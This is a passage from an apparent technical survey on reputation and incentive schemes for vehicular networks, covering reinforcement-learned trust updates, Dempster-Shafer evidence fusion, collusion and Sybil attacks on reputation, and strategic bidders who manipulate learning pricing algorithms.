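Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Cheating-Resilient Incentive Scheme for Mobile Crowdsensing Systems*, give more detailed results, using outdoor temperatures collected by taxis in Rome. Their platform estimates the true temperature from all the reports, giving more weight to users with better reputations. It then measures each user's contribution by how close their report was to the estimate. A user who contributes at least as much as expected gets full pay. The new reputation score is

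$$0.5 \times \text{old score} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{actual contribution}}{\text{expected contribution}},$$

with the fraction capped at 1. The platform prefers users with high scores for later tasks, so a cheat loses both pay and work.

The simulation covered 366 users over 24 hours. Users cheated by sending a random temperature between 2 and 24°C. When every user cheated in up to 20% of their tasks, the average estimate changed by at most 3.65%, or 0.4°C. Cheating lowered reputations by at least 1.64%, pay by at least 3.44% and the number of tasks by at least 2.20%. When only the user with the best reputation cheated, and did so every time, the average estimate changed by 0.18%.

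The estimate thus withstands random errors well, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a fifth of the taxis had all reported 24°C, their errors would have added up instead. The smallest penalties are so mild that a user who saves more than 3.44% of their pay by not measuring could still profit, at least until the loss of later tasks outweighs the saving. Reputations also recover quickly. A user with a score of 0.8 who contributes nothing falls to 0.4 but returns to 0.7 after one good report. Zhao and colleagues fixed in advance how often each user cheated, so the simulation doesn't show whether users would have stopped if they were free to choose.

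## Reputation and reward rules learned by reinforcement

In Zhao and colleagues' taxi scheme, the latest report always makes up half of a user's new reputation, so a dishonest user can recover most of a lost score with one good report. Several research groups have used reinforcement learning to choose that weight or the accompanying rewards. Their systems deal directly with false event reports and false ratings, whereas most of the learned auctions, contracts and prices deal with costs and effort.

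### How a report changes a score

One simulation in *Evaluating Granularity in Markov Chain-Based Trust Models for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) uses fixed rules to update drivers' trust scores, which all start at 0.6. Driver V0 broadcasts a warning and driver V1 disputes it. A roadside unit finds the dispute false, lowers V1's score and later raises V0's. Driver V3 then disputes two more of V0's warnings, and each time the unit lowers V3's score two minutes later. V3 ends up in the "bad" trust state and V0 in "outstanding", where further rewards can't raise the score.

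A learned system adds one more step. The platform estimates how many reports were true and uses the result as the reward for a learner, which then changes the update rule. Jasti, Griffith and Rathore (2024), in *A Multi-Level Dempster-Shafer and Reinforcement Learning-Based Reputation System*, use the rule

$$R_{\text{new}} = \varphi R_{\text{old}} + (1-\varphi)\,T,$$

where $T$ is the verdict on the latest report, 0.9 if it looks true and 0.1 if it looks false. The learner sets the smoothing factor $\varphi$, which is the weight of the vehicle's past.

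| | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after one detected lie, starting from 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Score after one honest report following that lie | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Long-run score before each lie, if the vehicle alternates truth and lies | 0.77 | 0.52 |

Suppose the platform ignores vehicles with a score below 0.6. A vehicle that starts at 0.8 and lies every time will fool the platform once if $\varphi$ is 0.2 and four times if it is 0.9. But a vehicle that alternates between lies and honest reports can fool the platform indefinitely if $\varphi$ is 0.2, because each honest report restores its score before the next lie. The best value of $\varphi$ therefore depends on how the liars behave, which is a reasonable argument for learning it.

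Changing $\varphi$ affects when a vehicle loses money for a lie, but not how much it loses in total. Suppose each 0.1 of reputation earns the vehicle 1 cent per round. With $\varphi = 0.2$, one detected lie costs it 6.4 cents in the first round, 1.28 in the second, and so on. With $\varphi = 0.9$, the lie costs it 0.8 cents, then 0.72, and so on. Both series add up to 8 cents, so neither setting deters a patient vehicle from a lie worth 10 cents.

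A rule that lowers scores faster than it raises them can do better. If the platform used 0.2 after a lie and 0.9 after an honest report, the same lie would cost a vehicle with a steady score of 0.9 a total of 64 cents. Wang and colleagues designed SPAD's score to fall quickly and recover slowly, using fixed weights. But an honest vehicle would also lose 64 cents if the platform wrongly judged one of its reports false.

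### Combining reports that conflict

The platform has to decide which reports were true before it can change any scores. Dempster-Shafer theory combines evidence from several sources and can assign some of each source's weight to "don't know".

Three cars cross a bridge. Car A's evidence gives a weight of 0.6 to ice and 0.4 to "don't know". Car B's gives 0.5 to each. The two don't contradict each other, so the question stays open only if both are unsure, which has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The remaining 0.8 goes to ice.

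Car C then gives a weight of 0.7 to a clear road and 0.3 to "don't know". The platform multiplies each weight from A and B by each weight from C:

| | C: clear, 0.7 | C: don't know, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B: ice, 0.8 | Contradiction, 0.56 | Ice, 0.24 |
| A and B: don't know, 0.2 | Clear, 0.14 | Don't know, 0.06 |

It discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, so that the weights again add up to 1. Ice gets 0.55, a clear road 0.32 and "don't know" 0.14. The 0.55 is the belief in ice. Adding the undecided weight gives its plausibility, 0.68, the most weight that ice could have if all the doubt were resolved in its favour. In general, the combined weight of a conclusion $X$ is

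$$m_{12}(X) = \frac{\sum_{Y \cap Z = X} m_1(Y)\,m_2(Z)}{1-K},$$

where $K$ is the weight of all the contradictions.

The calculation treats the sources as independent. If A and B belong to the same driver, the platform has counted one person's claim twice. With only A's evidence against C's, it would assign 0.31 to ice and 0.48 to a clear road, so adding the second account changes the verdict from a clear road to ice.

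### Learning the smoothing factor

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Reputation Policy in 5G Based Vehicular Communication Networks* (Gyawali, Qian and Hu, 2021) considers a network in which vehicles help detect misbehaviour by giving feedback on each other's messages. An attacker can make detection less accurate by sending false feedback, and can exploit a reputation update rule that is too weak or too strong. Edge servers therefore combine the feedback using Dempster-Shafer theory and use the result to predict the average number of true messages. A deep reinforcement learning agent then chooses the update policy that should encourage the most true feedback. In simulations, the learned policy produced more true feedback on average than an existing policy.

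According to Jasti and colleagues, those tests used the traffic simulator SUMO, with attackers making up 40% to 60% of vehicles. They criticise the study for relying on a central server and for not defining its attackers' behaviour in detail. The second criticism matters more for incentives, because an increase in true feedback shows that honesty has become more profitable only if the simulated attackers choose what to send based on what they gain.

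#### Three levels of evidence

Jasti and colleagues built their own system on this design, with more sources of evidence:

1. **Ratings by other vehicles.** Each vehicle compares the positions its neighbours broadcast with those its own sensors measure. It updates their scores and sends them to a roadside unit, which combines them.
2. **A check on the raters.** The unit compares each rating with the combined result. If they differ by more than 0.2, the difference becomes the weight of evidence that the rater is malicious.
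3. **The unit's own measurements.** On a cycle of 20 steps, the unit compares vehicles' stated positions with its own sensor readings.

The unit combines all three by the Dempster-Shafer rule. If the plausibility that a vehicle is malicious exceeds 0.3, the unit treats all of that vehicle's ratings as false. A deep Q-network at a central authority then learns from the following:

- **State:** the previous smoothing factor, the vehicles' average reputation and the previous reward.
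- **Action:** the next smoothing factor, which every vehicle then uses.
- **Reward:** the share of ratings that the platform considers true.

In the tests, attackers made up 20% or 80% of the vehicles and added random errors to their measurements of others' positions. At the first level, they made honest vehicles look malicious in both cases. The roadside unit's measurements identified the attackers in every cycle, and the final scores did so from about the 20th step. The reward ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 with 20% attackers and from 0.80 to 0.99 with 80%. In a direct comparison, the reward ranged from 0.8 to 0.95, against 0.5 to 0.95 for Gyawali and colleagues' method.

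The attackers, however, sent false measurements only when $\varphi$ was at least 0.4. The learner settled on values between 0.1 and 0.4, so it may simply have found values that turn the attack off. Jasti and colleagues write that the learner's choices effectively compel vehicles to report accurately, but the simulated attackers neither gain from a smear nor lose anything when their scores fall.

#### Colluding vehicles

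This problem is easier to see in the same team's follow-up study, *Detecting and Mitigating Colluding Attacks in Connected Vehicles using Reinforcement Learning*, in which Jasti, Griffith and Rathore made half the vehicles collude. Members of a colluding group praise one another and falsify their measurements of honest vehicles nearby. The study compares a deep Q-network with PPO and with an actor-critic method, in which one network output chooses the action and another estimates how good the situation is. The table gives averages for episodes 500 to 750.

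| Learner | Smoothing factor | Reward | Malicious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 0.72 | 0.61 | 46.8 |
| Actor-critic | 0.94 | 1.00 | 4.19 |
| PPO | 0.77 | 1.00 | 3.95 |

The choice of algorithm matters even when there is only one number to set. PPO stopped the false ratings after about 100 episodes and actor-critic after about 120, but the deep Q-network never stopped them.

The successful settings in the follow-up are high, whereas the first study favoured low ones. The follow-up describes attackers that act when $\varphi$ is low, meaning that the rule favours new observations over past reputation. However, its formula still has them attack when $\varphi$ is 0.4 or more, as in the first study, which doesn't fit the results. In each study, the learner found a setting at which the scripted attackers stop. Before using either setting, a road operator would need to know that real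 attackers respond to $\varphi$ in the same way.

#### Other things a learner can set

A platform can also use deep reinforcement learning (DRL) to set the minimum credibility score a car needs. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems that is Resilient to Rapid Performance Fluctuations* (2025) describes a system for edge servers that buy data from self-driving cars. DRL adjusts the minimum as conditions change, and the server buys from the most trustworthy car. The score is a weighted sum of familiarity and freshness. Raising the minimum excludes more dishonest cars, but it also excludes honest cars that the server hasn't dealt with before.

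*A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* lists a scheme that uses fuzzy logic to score a vehicle's own experience of another's cooperation, honesty and responsibility. The scheme uses Q-learning to evaluate indirect trust, which comes from other vehicles' opinions.

Learned rewards are still rare in this field. Xu and colleagues compared 13 trust systems published in 2023 and 2024 for urgent safety messages. They listed only two with incentives based on reinforcement learning, and both used plain Q-learning.

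### When the reward measures agreement

The signal that trains a learner limits how honest it can become. In Jasti and colleagues' system, the first two levels of evidence amount to a vote. Their formulas turn a rating of 0.9 into a weight of 0.9 on "honest", 0.1 on "malicious" and none on "don't know". Under the Dempster-Shafer rule, a rating of 0.9 and one of 0.1 then cancel out exactly, and the side with more raters wins.

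Suppose five vehicles rate car A, which is honest. Honest raters give it 0.9 and attackers give it 0.1. With two honest raters and three attackers, the combined score is 0.1. At the second level, each honest rater looks malicious because its rating differs from the combined score by 0.8, while the attackers' ratings match it. The next table shows the reward the learner would get if the platform used only these two levels.

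| Honest raters | Attackers | Verdict on car A | Reward | True share of honest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Honest | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | Malicious | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 5 | Malicious | 1.0 | 0 |

The reward is the same whether everyone tells the truth or everyone lies. Once attackers are the majority, the learner's reward rises when another honest rater joins them, so training makes the rule worse. Payments for matching reports have the same weakness.

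The roadside unit's own measurements are meant to prevent this, but the formula gives them too little weight. Suppose the majority has also smeared an honest rater. The first level of votes gives "malicious" a weight of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.8, while the unit's measurement that the rater reports its position correctly gives it only 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.072 for "malicious", against 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018 for "honest". The combined suspicion is 0.072/0.090 = 0.8, far above the cut-off of 0.3.

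Another flaw, at least in the formula as printed, is that the unit checks only a car's report of its own position. A car that reports its position correctly but lies about its neighbours would pass.

A platform could instead check a random sample of ratings against its own sensors and calculate the learner's reward from that sample alone. In the four cases above, the average reward would be 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A small sample would make the reward noisy and training slower, and the approach still works only for things the sensors can measure.

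Agreement between vehicles is a useful test of a report when most vehicles are honest. *CATS* (2025), a trust framework for cooperating self-driving vehicles, simulated traffic in Berlin and Boston. It filtered out bad messages 230 times better on average than the next best system, which relied on reputation alone. The advantage came largely from a "majority view", in which a vehicle compares information from several sources. CATS had about three times as many false positives as a version of the reputation system tuned to avoid them. All vehicles behaved well at the start of the simulation, and comparing sources requires more than one vehicle to have seen the event.

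#### TI-BIoV

*TI-BIoV* (2023) tries to remove personal judgment from trust scores, on the premise that schemes based on user feedback are vulnerable to smears and collusion. A vehicle's score depends on how far its traffic information deviates from a value calculated from other related traffic information. Vehicles with high scores help approve records on a blockchain, and a Q-learning algorithm sets incentives according to the measured accuracy of the reports. A prototype ran stably for a long time with incentives for both the platform and the vehicles.

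Scoring drivers by how far their reports deviate from a comparison value prevents a driver with a grudge from giving another driver a bad rating. But the comparison value still comes from vehicles. If three cars report 30, 31 and 32 km/h and a fourth reports 60, the fourth car is probably wrong. But if three colluding cars report 5 km/h on an empty road and an honest car reports 60, the honest car has the largest deviation. Without data from another source, such as a roadside camera, a learner that rewards small deviations would favor the colluders.

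### Test questions with known answers

Collaborative intrusion detection offers another way to check reports against the truth. In *Privacy-aware Anomaly Detection and Notification Enhancement for VANET*, Zheng, Ni and Lu have vehicles ask one another how severe certain security alarms are. The sender randomly mixes genuine requests for help with tests to which it already knows the answer, so that the recipient can't tell them apart.

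Let $F$ be the average quality of a vehicle's answers, with recent ones counting more, and $x$ the share of questions it answers with "don't know". Once there are enough answers, its trust score is

$$T = (F - T_s)(1-x)^d + T_s,$$

where $T_s$ is the score of a stranger and $d$ sets the penalty for "don't know". The penalty is supposed to make vehicles answer whenever they can, but it works only for good vehicles. With $T_s = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, a vehicle whose answers average 0.9 falls to 0.7 if it replies "don't know" half the time. One whose answers average 0.2 rises to 0.35 by doing the same. If it never commits to an answer, it gets 0.5.

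When a vehicle finds that another has a low score, it can report the suspect to a roadside unit and send the test questions and both vehicles' answers. The unit first checks whether the reporting vehicle is trustworthy. It then combines the evidence with evidence from other units and warns nearby vehicles if the suspect's score is too low.

The accuser gives up some privacy by sending this evidence, so the unit rewards it with a higher starting trust score, which gets it faster answers from other vehicles. In slow traffic, a Stackelberg game sets the reward. In fast traffic, vehicles pass too quickly for the unit to count them, and each vehicle uses a double duelling deep Q-network to decide how much to report. "Double" means one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value, which reduces overestimation. "Duelling" means the network separately estimates how good the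 situation is and how much better each action is than the alternatives.

- **State:** the vehicle's average speed and its trust score.
- **Action:** the number of reports to send.
- **Reward:** the roadside unit's estimated payoff, with a bonus if the action falls within a range calculated in advance by formula.

Zheng and colleagues reward the vehicle with the unit's payoff, which the vehicle estimates from its own speed because speed indicates how many other vehicles are nearby. They acknowledge that the reward would normally be the vehicle's own payoff. They use the unit's payoff because they want each choice to match the equilibrium, but a selfish vehicle would have no reason to train on it.

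In the simulations, vehicles sent more reports than under a conventional incentive, and the network settled faster than versions without the bonus. Zheng and colleagues conclude that more reports will improve detection. However, none of the simulated vehicles lied, and the incentive formula bases the reward on the amount reported, not its accuracy, although they describe the reward as being for successfully detecting an anomaly. The test questions are therefore the only check on accusers' honesty. They show whether a vehicle can grade alarms and is willing to do so, but a vehicle could answer them all correctly and still lie about ice.

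### Attacks on reputation scores

An attacker can abuse a reputation score in several ways. *Secured Traffic Monitoring in VANET* (2019) describes the on-off attack, in which a vehicle with a good reputation starts to misbehave or an outsider takes control of it. Bad-mouthing means giving unfairly low ratings, and ballot stuffing means giving unfairly high ones. In a Sybil attack, the attacker rates vehicles from many accounts at once. An attacker can also discard a bad score by returning under a new identity. Researchers often call this whitewashing, but Xu and colleagues use that word for hiding a bad record behind a run of good behaviour.

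Most tests cover only one or two of these. *Permissioned Blockchain for Efficient and Secure Resource Sharing in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2019) tested a change in conduct, in which ten vehicles first did their share of the checking properly 80% of the time, then only 10%. A fixed rule that weighted opinions by familiarity and timeliness detected all of them three minutes sooner than a rival scheme. The vehicles changed once and did not try to rebuild their scores afterwards.

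| Study | Lies in the simulation | Number or share of liars |
|---|---|---|
| Gyawali and colleagues | False feedback | 40–60% |
| Jasti and colleagues, first study | Unfair blame | 20% and 80% |
| Jasti and colleagues, second study | Unfair blame, and praise within a group | 50% |
| Zheng and colleagues | None | None |
| *Evaluating Granularity in Markov Chain-Based Trust Models for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* | False disputes of true warnings | Three drivers |
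| *Permissioned Blockchain for Efficient and Secure Resource Sharing in Vehicular Edge Computing* | One change from good conduct to bad | Ten vehicles |

In *HDRS*, Liu, Ma and colleagues criticise earlier schemes for ignoring vehicles that behave intelligently to avoid detection, and they vary the interval between reputation updates. Jasti and colleagues describe their roadside checks as random, but the checks run on a fixed cycle. A vehicle that worked out the cycle could report honestly during the checks and lie between them.

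Neither Jasti and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues simulated a vehicle that changes its identity or controls several accounts. Either tactic could defeat a well-trained update rule. With $\varphi = 0.9$, a vehicle whose score has fallen to 0.1 needs seven honest reports to climb back above 0.5. If new identities start at 0.5, a new pseudonym restores its score to that level immediately. If the learner responds to lies by making scores recover more slowly, it makes a new identity more valuable. Starting everyone at 0.1 would remove that advantage, but honest vehicles would lose their reputation each time they switched pseudonyms for privacy, unless the platform could carry the score over.

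The platform also needs to recognise honest mistakes, because reports from a car with a misaligned sensor conflict with those of nearby cars, just as deliberately false reports do. The thesis *An Innovative Reputation System for Trustworthy and Secure Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* proposes a reporting scheme, for areas with poor connections, that distinguishes between honest reporters, system errors and malicious behaviour. The scheme was 98% effective at telling these apart in experiments.

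## Vehicles that manipulate what the platform learns

The proofs that honest reporting is a vehicle's best strategy under a fixed price or in a VCG auction cover a single round. A platform that learns uses today's bids and refusals to set tomorrow's rule, so a vehicle may give up some profit today to get better terms later. A rule can therefore be incentive compatible for cost reports in each round taken alone and still reward lying over a month.

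*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) gives the example of a seller who charges 0.5 on the first day and afterwards charges whatever price would have earned the most from the bids so far. Each day's buyer faces a take-it-or-leave-it price, so a buyer who cares only about that day has no reason to lie. But a buyer who finds the price too high loses nothing by bidding almost zero, and one who wants the item can bid exactly the price. Both bids lower later prices, and the seller may end up charging close to zero. If a platform buys from vehicles in the same way, the vehicles overstate their costs and the price rises instead.

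### Refusing a profitable price

Vehicles can mislead the platform even if they never state a cost. Suppose a clip costs a vehicle 2 cents to provide, and the platform offers it 4 cents on Monday. If the vehicle accepts, the platform concludes that 4 cents is enough and offers the same on Tuesday. If it refuses, the platform concludes that the vehicle's cost is above 4 cents and offers 7 cents.

By accepting, the vehicle earns 2 cents on each day. By refusing, it earns nothing on Monday and 5 cents on Tuesday. Let $\gamma$ now be the weight the vehicle gives to the next day's profit. Refusing is better if $5\gamma > 2 + 2\gamma$, which means $\gamma > 2/3$. In general, if the first price is $p$, the cost is $c$, and the next price is $p_A$ after acceptance and $p_R$ after refusal, a vehicle that would sell on Tuesday either way gains by refusing when

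$$\gamma\,(p_R - p_A) > p - c.$$

If a clip is worth 10 cents to the platform, the refusal cuts its two-day profit from 12 cents to 3, while the vehicle gains at most 1 cent.

If the higher price lasted indefinitely, refusing would be profitable for any $\gamma$ above 0.4. The weight $\gamma$ also reflects the chance that the vehicle will deal with the platform again. It is close to 1 for a taxi that passes the same corner every day and close to 0 for a tourist's car.

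### What patience costs the platform

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) analyses this problem for websites that repeatedly sell advertising space to the same buyer. The seller announces its pricing algorithm and commits to it, and the buyer then chooses the strategy that earns it the most over all $T$ rounds. The seller's "strategic regret" is the revenue it would have earned by charging an honest buyer the best fixed price, minus the revenue it actually earns.

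Ordinary no-regret learning can fail badly by this measure. If the buyer accepts only very low prices, the learner correctly finds that they bring in the most money, so the buyer profits sooner when the learner is faster.

The results carry over directly to a platform that buys clips worth 1 unit each. If it pays $r$, it keeps $1-r$, which corresponds to the seller's price. The vehicle's profit is

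$$r - c = (1-c) - (1-r),$$

so the vehicle is in the same position as a buyer who values the item at $1-c$.

The platform's loss depends on the vehicle's horizon, $T_\gamma = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the horizon never exceeds 10, however long the trading lasts, but with $\gamma = 1$ it equals $T$. Amin and colleagues proved that every algorithm has strategic regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$ against some buyer, so the seller's average loss per round never shrinks to zero if that buyer cares as much about the distant future as about today.

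One pricing algorithm, designed for a buyer whose value never changes, has regret of order $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$. In the vehicle version, the platform first offers nothing, then reduces the share it keeps by a small percentage after each refusal. Over a million rounds, an honest vehicle with a cost of 0.4 would let the platform earn 600,000 units. If the vehicle's discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the regret bound limits the platform's loss to about 24,600 units, or 4%. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, the bound exceeds 600,000 units, so it doesn't guarantee the platform any earnings.

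If the buyer's value varies at random, the seller can divide time into phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase it tries every price on a list a set number of times, then charges the most profitable one until the phase ends. The buyer has no reason to lie after the trials, because those rounds don't affect future prices. Lying during the trials means giving up good deals, and the buyer loses more this way when there are more trials. The regret is of order $T^\alpha + T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$, ignoring logarithms, where the designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the chance of a sale varies continuously with price.

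Later algorithms do much better when the value is fixed. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) introduced one that deters buyers from refusing prices below their value. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), the best possible regret grows only as $\log\log T$ for $\gamma$ below 1, but is proportional to $T$ for $\gamma = 1$.

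A vehicle's cost changes with traffic and battery charge, so results that assume fixed values fit poorly. Research on buying work often avoids the problem by assumption. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013) describes a basic model in which a buyer makes repeated price offers to workers who ignore the future, usually by assuming a new worker in each round. This assumption suits passing traffic better than commuters, who return.

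### Auctions that learn who does good work

The platform may also need to learn how often each vehicle delivers a usable clip. It can learn this only by hiring the vehicle, so it must balance trying vehicles to learn about them (exploration) against hiring the one that looks best (exploitation). Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines.

The platform lacks some of the information it needs to make vehicles bid honestly. Under Myerson's formula, vehicle A's payment depends on how much work it would have won with higher bids. Suppose A bids 4 cents, wins Monday's job and delivers a good clip. If A had bid 6 cents, B would have won the job instead. Whether the platform would then have chosen A on Tuesday depends on how good B's clip would have been, which is unknown because B never filmed one.

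Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, worked out how requiring honest bids restricts auctions where advertisers pay per click and the auctioneer doesn't know how often users click on each advertisement. Honest bidding had to be each advertiser's best choice, whatever the others bid and whichever advertisements users would click. For two bidders, they proved that a deterministic auction must then separate exploration from exploitation, meaning that bids can't affect who wins a round if its result can affect later choices. The theorem assumes a mild technical condition and that multiplying all bids by the same number doesn't change who wins.

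With this separation, the welfare loss over $T$ rounds with $k$ bidders is at least of order $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For a fixed number of bidders, an ordinary bandit algorithm that receives honest bids loses only about $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these losses are 10,000 and 1,000. For three or more bidders, the proof also assumes that a bidder can't move a round from one competitor to another by changing its own bid.

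Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, found the same $T^{2/3}$ rate for lost revenue, compared with a Vickrey auction that knows the click rates. Their "price of truthfulness" is the extra factor of $T^{1/6}$ over $\sqrt{T}$, which is 10 for a million rounds. A simple auction achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors. It first shows every advertisement equally often, free of charge, to estimate the click rates, then fixes those estimates and uses them to weight the bids in second-price auctions. Bids never influence the estimates, so no bidder can gain later by lying now. Feng, Liaw and Zhou (2024), in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, reduced the loss to order $\sqrt{T}$ when advertisers care only about the current round.

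Vehicles differ from advertisers in three ways. An advertiser gains from a free trial, but a vehicle that films test clips without pay loses money, so the platform would have to pay every vehicle a test fee that covers even the highest cost and doesn't depend on the bids. A vehicle also spends fuel on clips that fail, whereas an advertiser gains only when users click. Finally, users decide whether to click on an ad, but a driver can clean the lens for the test period and neglect it afterwards. *An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement* (2015) is closer to the vehicle case because its buyer learns sellers' quality while asking for their private costs and capacities.

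Frozen estimates also work poorly when road conditions change, since a camera that works well at noon may be useless at night. *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2023) argues that freezing estimates is impractical when conditions differ from round to round, and aims only for honesty within each round.

### Random payments recover much of the loss

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, showed how to set payments without the missing information. Applied to vehicles that state costs, their method works roughly as follows. The platform usually leaves a vehicle's bid alone, but with a small probability $\mu$ it replaces the bid with a random higher one. It then runs its learning algorithm once on the resulting bids. The vehicle always receives its stated cost for the work it does. If the platform changed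 its bid, the vehicle may also receive a large bonus, which on average supplies the information rent that Myerson's formula requires. The platform thus observes what happens at a higher bid instead of guessing.

The learning algorithm must be monotone. Honest bidding is then the best strategy on average over the platform's random draws, whatever the pattern of good and bad clips, and an honest bidder does not lose money in any draw. The welfare loss falls back to order $\sqrt{T}$.

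The drawback is that payments vary enormously from run to run. If $\mu$ is 0.01 and a vehicle is due an average rent of 2 dollars per run, it receives about 200 dollars in one run out of a hundred and no rent in the others. A larger $\mu$ makes the bonuses smaller but changes the outcome more often. The updated version of the 2010 paper cites a proof that no method can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. The guarantee also assumes that bidders care only about their average profit, though many drivers would prefer a steady 2 dollars. It further assumes that they submit one bid for the whole run and wait until the end for their money.

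### Honest forecasts over many rounds

The results so far concern costs. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) studies a setting closer to event reports. In a road version of this setting, several vehicles forecast the chance of ice on a bridge, and the platform passes one forecast to drivers and later learns whether there was ice. Each vehicle's goal is to have its forecast chosen as often as possible, perhaps because the platform pays a fee each time.

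Choosing the vehicle with the best record would reward exaggeration. Suppose five vehicles all believe that the chance of ice is 70%. If four report 70% and the fifth reports 100%, the fifth has the best record whenever there is ice, so it believes it has a 70% chance of being chosen. If it had also reported 70%, all five would have tied and its chance would have been 20%.

The new mechanism replaces the ranking with lotteries. For each past event, the platform picks one vehicle at random and gives it a penalty point with probability

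$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \text{loss},$$

where the loss measures the forecast's error on a scale from 0 to 1. It redraws all the points every round and chooses the vehicle with the fewest. If the loss is the squared error, a vehicle that believes 70% expects a loss of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Exaggerating therefore raises its chance of a penalty from 55.25% to 57.5% when the platform picks it, without affecting anyone else's.

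Komiyama and colleagues proved that honesty is the only best strategy for being chosen in any future round. With $N$ forecasters, the loss relative to the best one is of order $\sqrt{TN}$, ignoring logarithms. It rises to $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}$ if the platform sees only the chosen vehicle's forecast. These are the first mechanisms that keep forward-looking forecasters exactly honest while the average relative loss shrinks to zero.

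The platform must learn the outcome of every round, so reports of ice that melts before anyone observes it are still a problem. The proof also assumes that forecasters treat rounds as independent, although ice on Monday makes ice on Tuesday more likely. It covers only vehicles that want to be chosen, so it doesn't apply to drivers who lie to keep other traffic off a street.

### Limiting what one vehicle can change

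Huang and colleagues defend against the false bids in their example in two ways. The seller occasionally picks a price at random, so a buyer whose bid is far from the truth sometimes misses a good deal or makes a bad one. The seller also limits how far a single bid can shift later prices by adding noise to its learning, using differential privacy, a set of techniques for hiding any one person's effect on a calculation. The noise isn't enough by itself, because one false bid can change the prices other buyers see, and so change their later bids.

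Bidders have no reason to misreport by much under this scheme, though they don't become perfectly honest. The regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, so the method needs a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an average loss of 0.1 per round takes 10,000 rounds, and reaching 0.01 takes 100 million. The method also requires that bidders be impatient or take part in only a small share of the rounds, and that they not see the results of rounds they missed. A forum where drivers compare prices would break the last condition.

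A large population limits manipulation only if its members act separately. Suppose the price follows the average of 1,000 bids. One vehicle that overstates its cost by 5 cents raises the price by 0.005 cents. If all 200 taxis in a fleet do the same, the price rises by 1 cent, and each taxi receives the increase. The platform therefore has to limit each owner's influence, which is difficult when vehicles use pseudonyms.

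Another defence is to learn more slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a leader that waits $D$ rounds before it uses a follower's response. If each round's payoff lies between 0 and 1, the follower will sacrifice at most

$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

in any round to mislead the leader. Return to the vehicle that gives up 2 cents by refusing Monday's price, and suppose the refusal raises all later prices by 3 cents, starting $D$ days later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the vehicle gains 27 cents if the delay is one day, but only 1.94 cents if it is 26 days, so it accepts the price. A vehicle with a cost of 3.9 cents gives up only 0.1 cents and would still refuse.

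The platform thus needs a learning method that tolerates small lies. Haghtalab and colleagues designed such methods for several kinds of game. For pricing, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T} + T_\gamma$, so patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Their main algorithms assume that the leader knows $\gamma$, and they collect responses in batches, which has the same effect as a delay. The delay must be long when vehicles are patient. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the platform needs a delay of 917 rounds to keep the sacrifice below 0.01, and meanwhile it sets prices using old information.

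### When both sides learn

Drivers' software might learn to mislead a pricing algorithm, even though most drivers won't work out how to do it themselves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research in which bidders learn to exploit a seller that adjusts its auction to past bids, even without fully knowing how the seller adjusts it. It calls for learned auctions that can withstand bidders who deliberately distort the training data.

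The platform can exploit vehicles' software too. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reviews a result about "mean-based" learners, which favour whatever has worked best on average so far. If a seller knows that a buyer uses such a learner, it can capture the buyer's entire gain from trade. A learner is safe from this manipulation, at least in the standard games covered by the proof, if its "swap regret" vanishes, meaning that in hindsight it could have gained almost nothing per round by always replacing one of its actions with another. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) proves that a simple feedback controller also resists manipulation in repeated auctions with budgets, provided the bidders' values come from the same distribution in every round.

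*Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026), an experiment outside traffic, tests the theory's predictions about behaviour and revenue using bidders that learn by repeated play. It also searches over payment schedules in a game with four bidders. Among the vehicle studies, Wang and colleagues' dual-currency auction came close to a full test because the companies learned to bid while the operator learned to allocate.

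By contrast, the vehicles in Zhang and colleagues' bandwidth market considered only the current round. Because the platform's network set prices using past purchases, a vehicle that planned ahead might have lowered the price by buying less for a while. Researchers could test this by training one vehicle to maximise its total profit over many rounds while the platform's network keeps learning.

### False feedback from malicious vehicles

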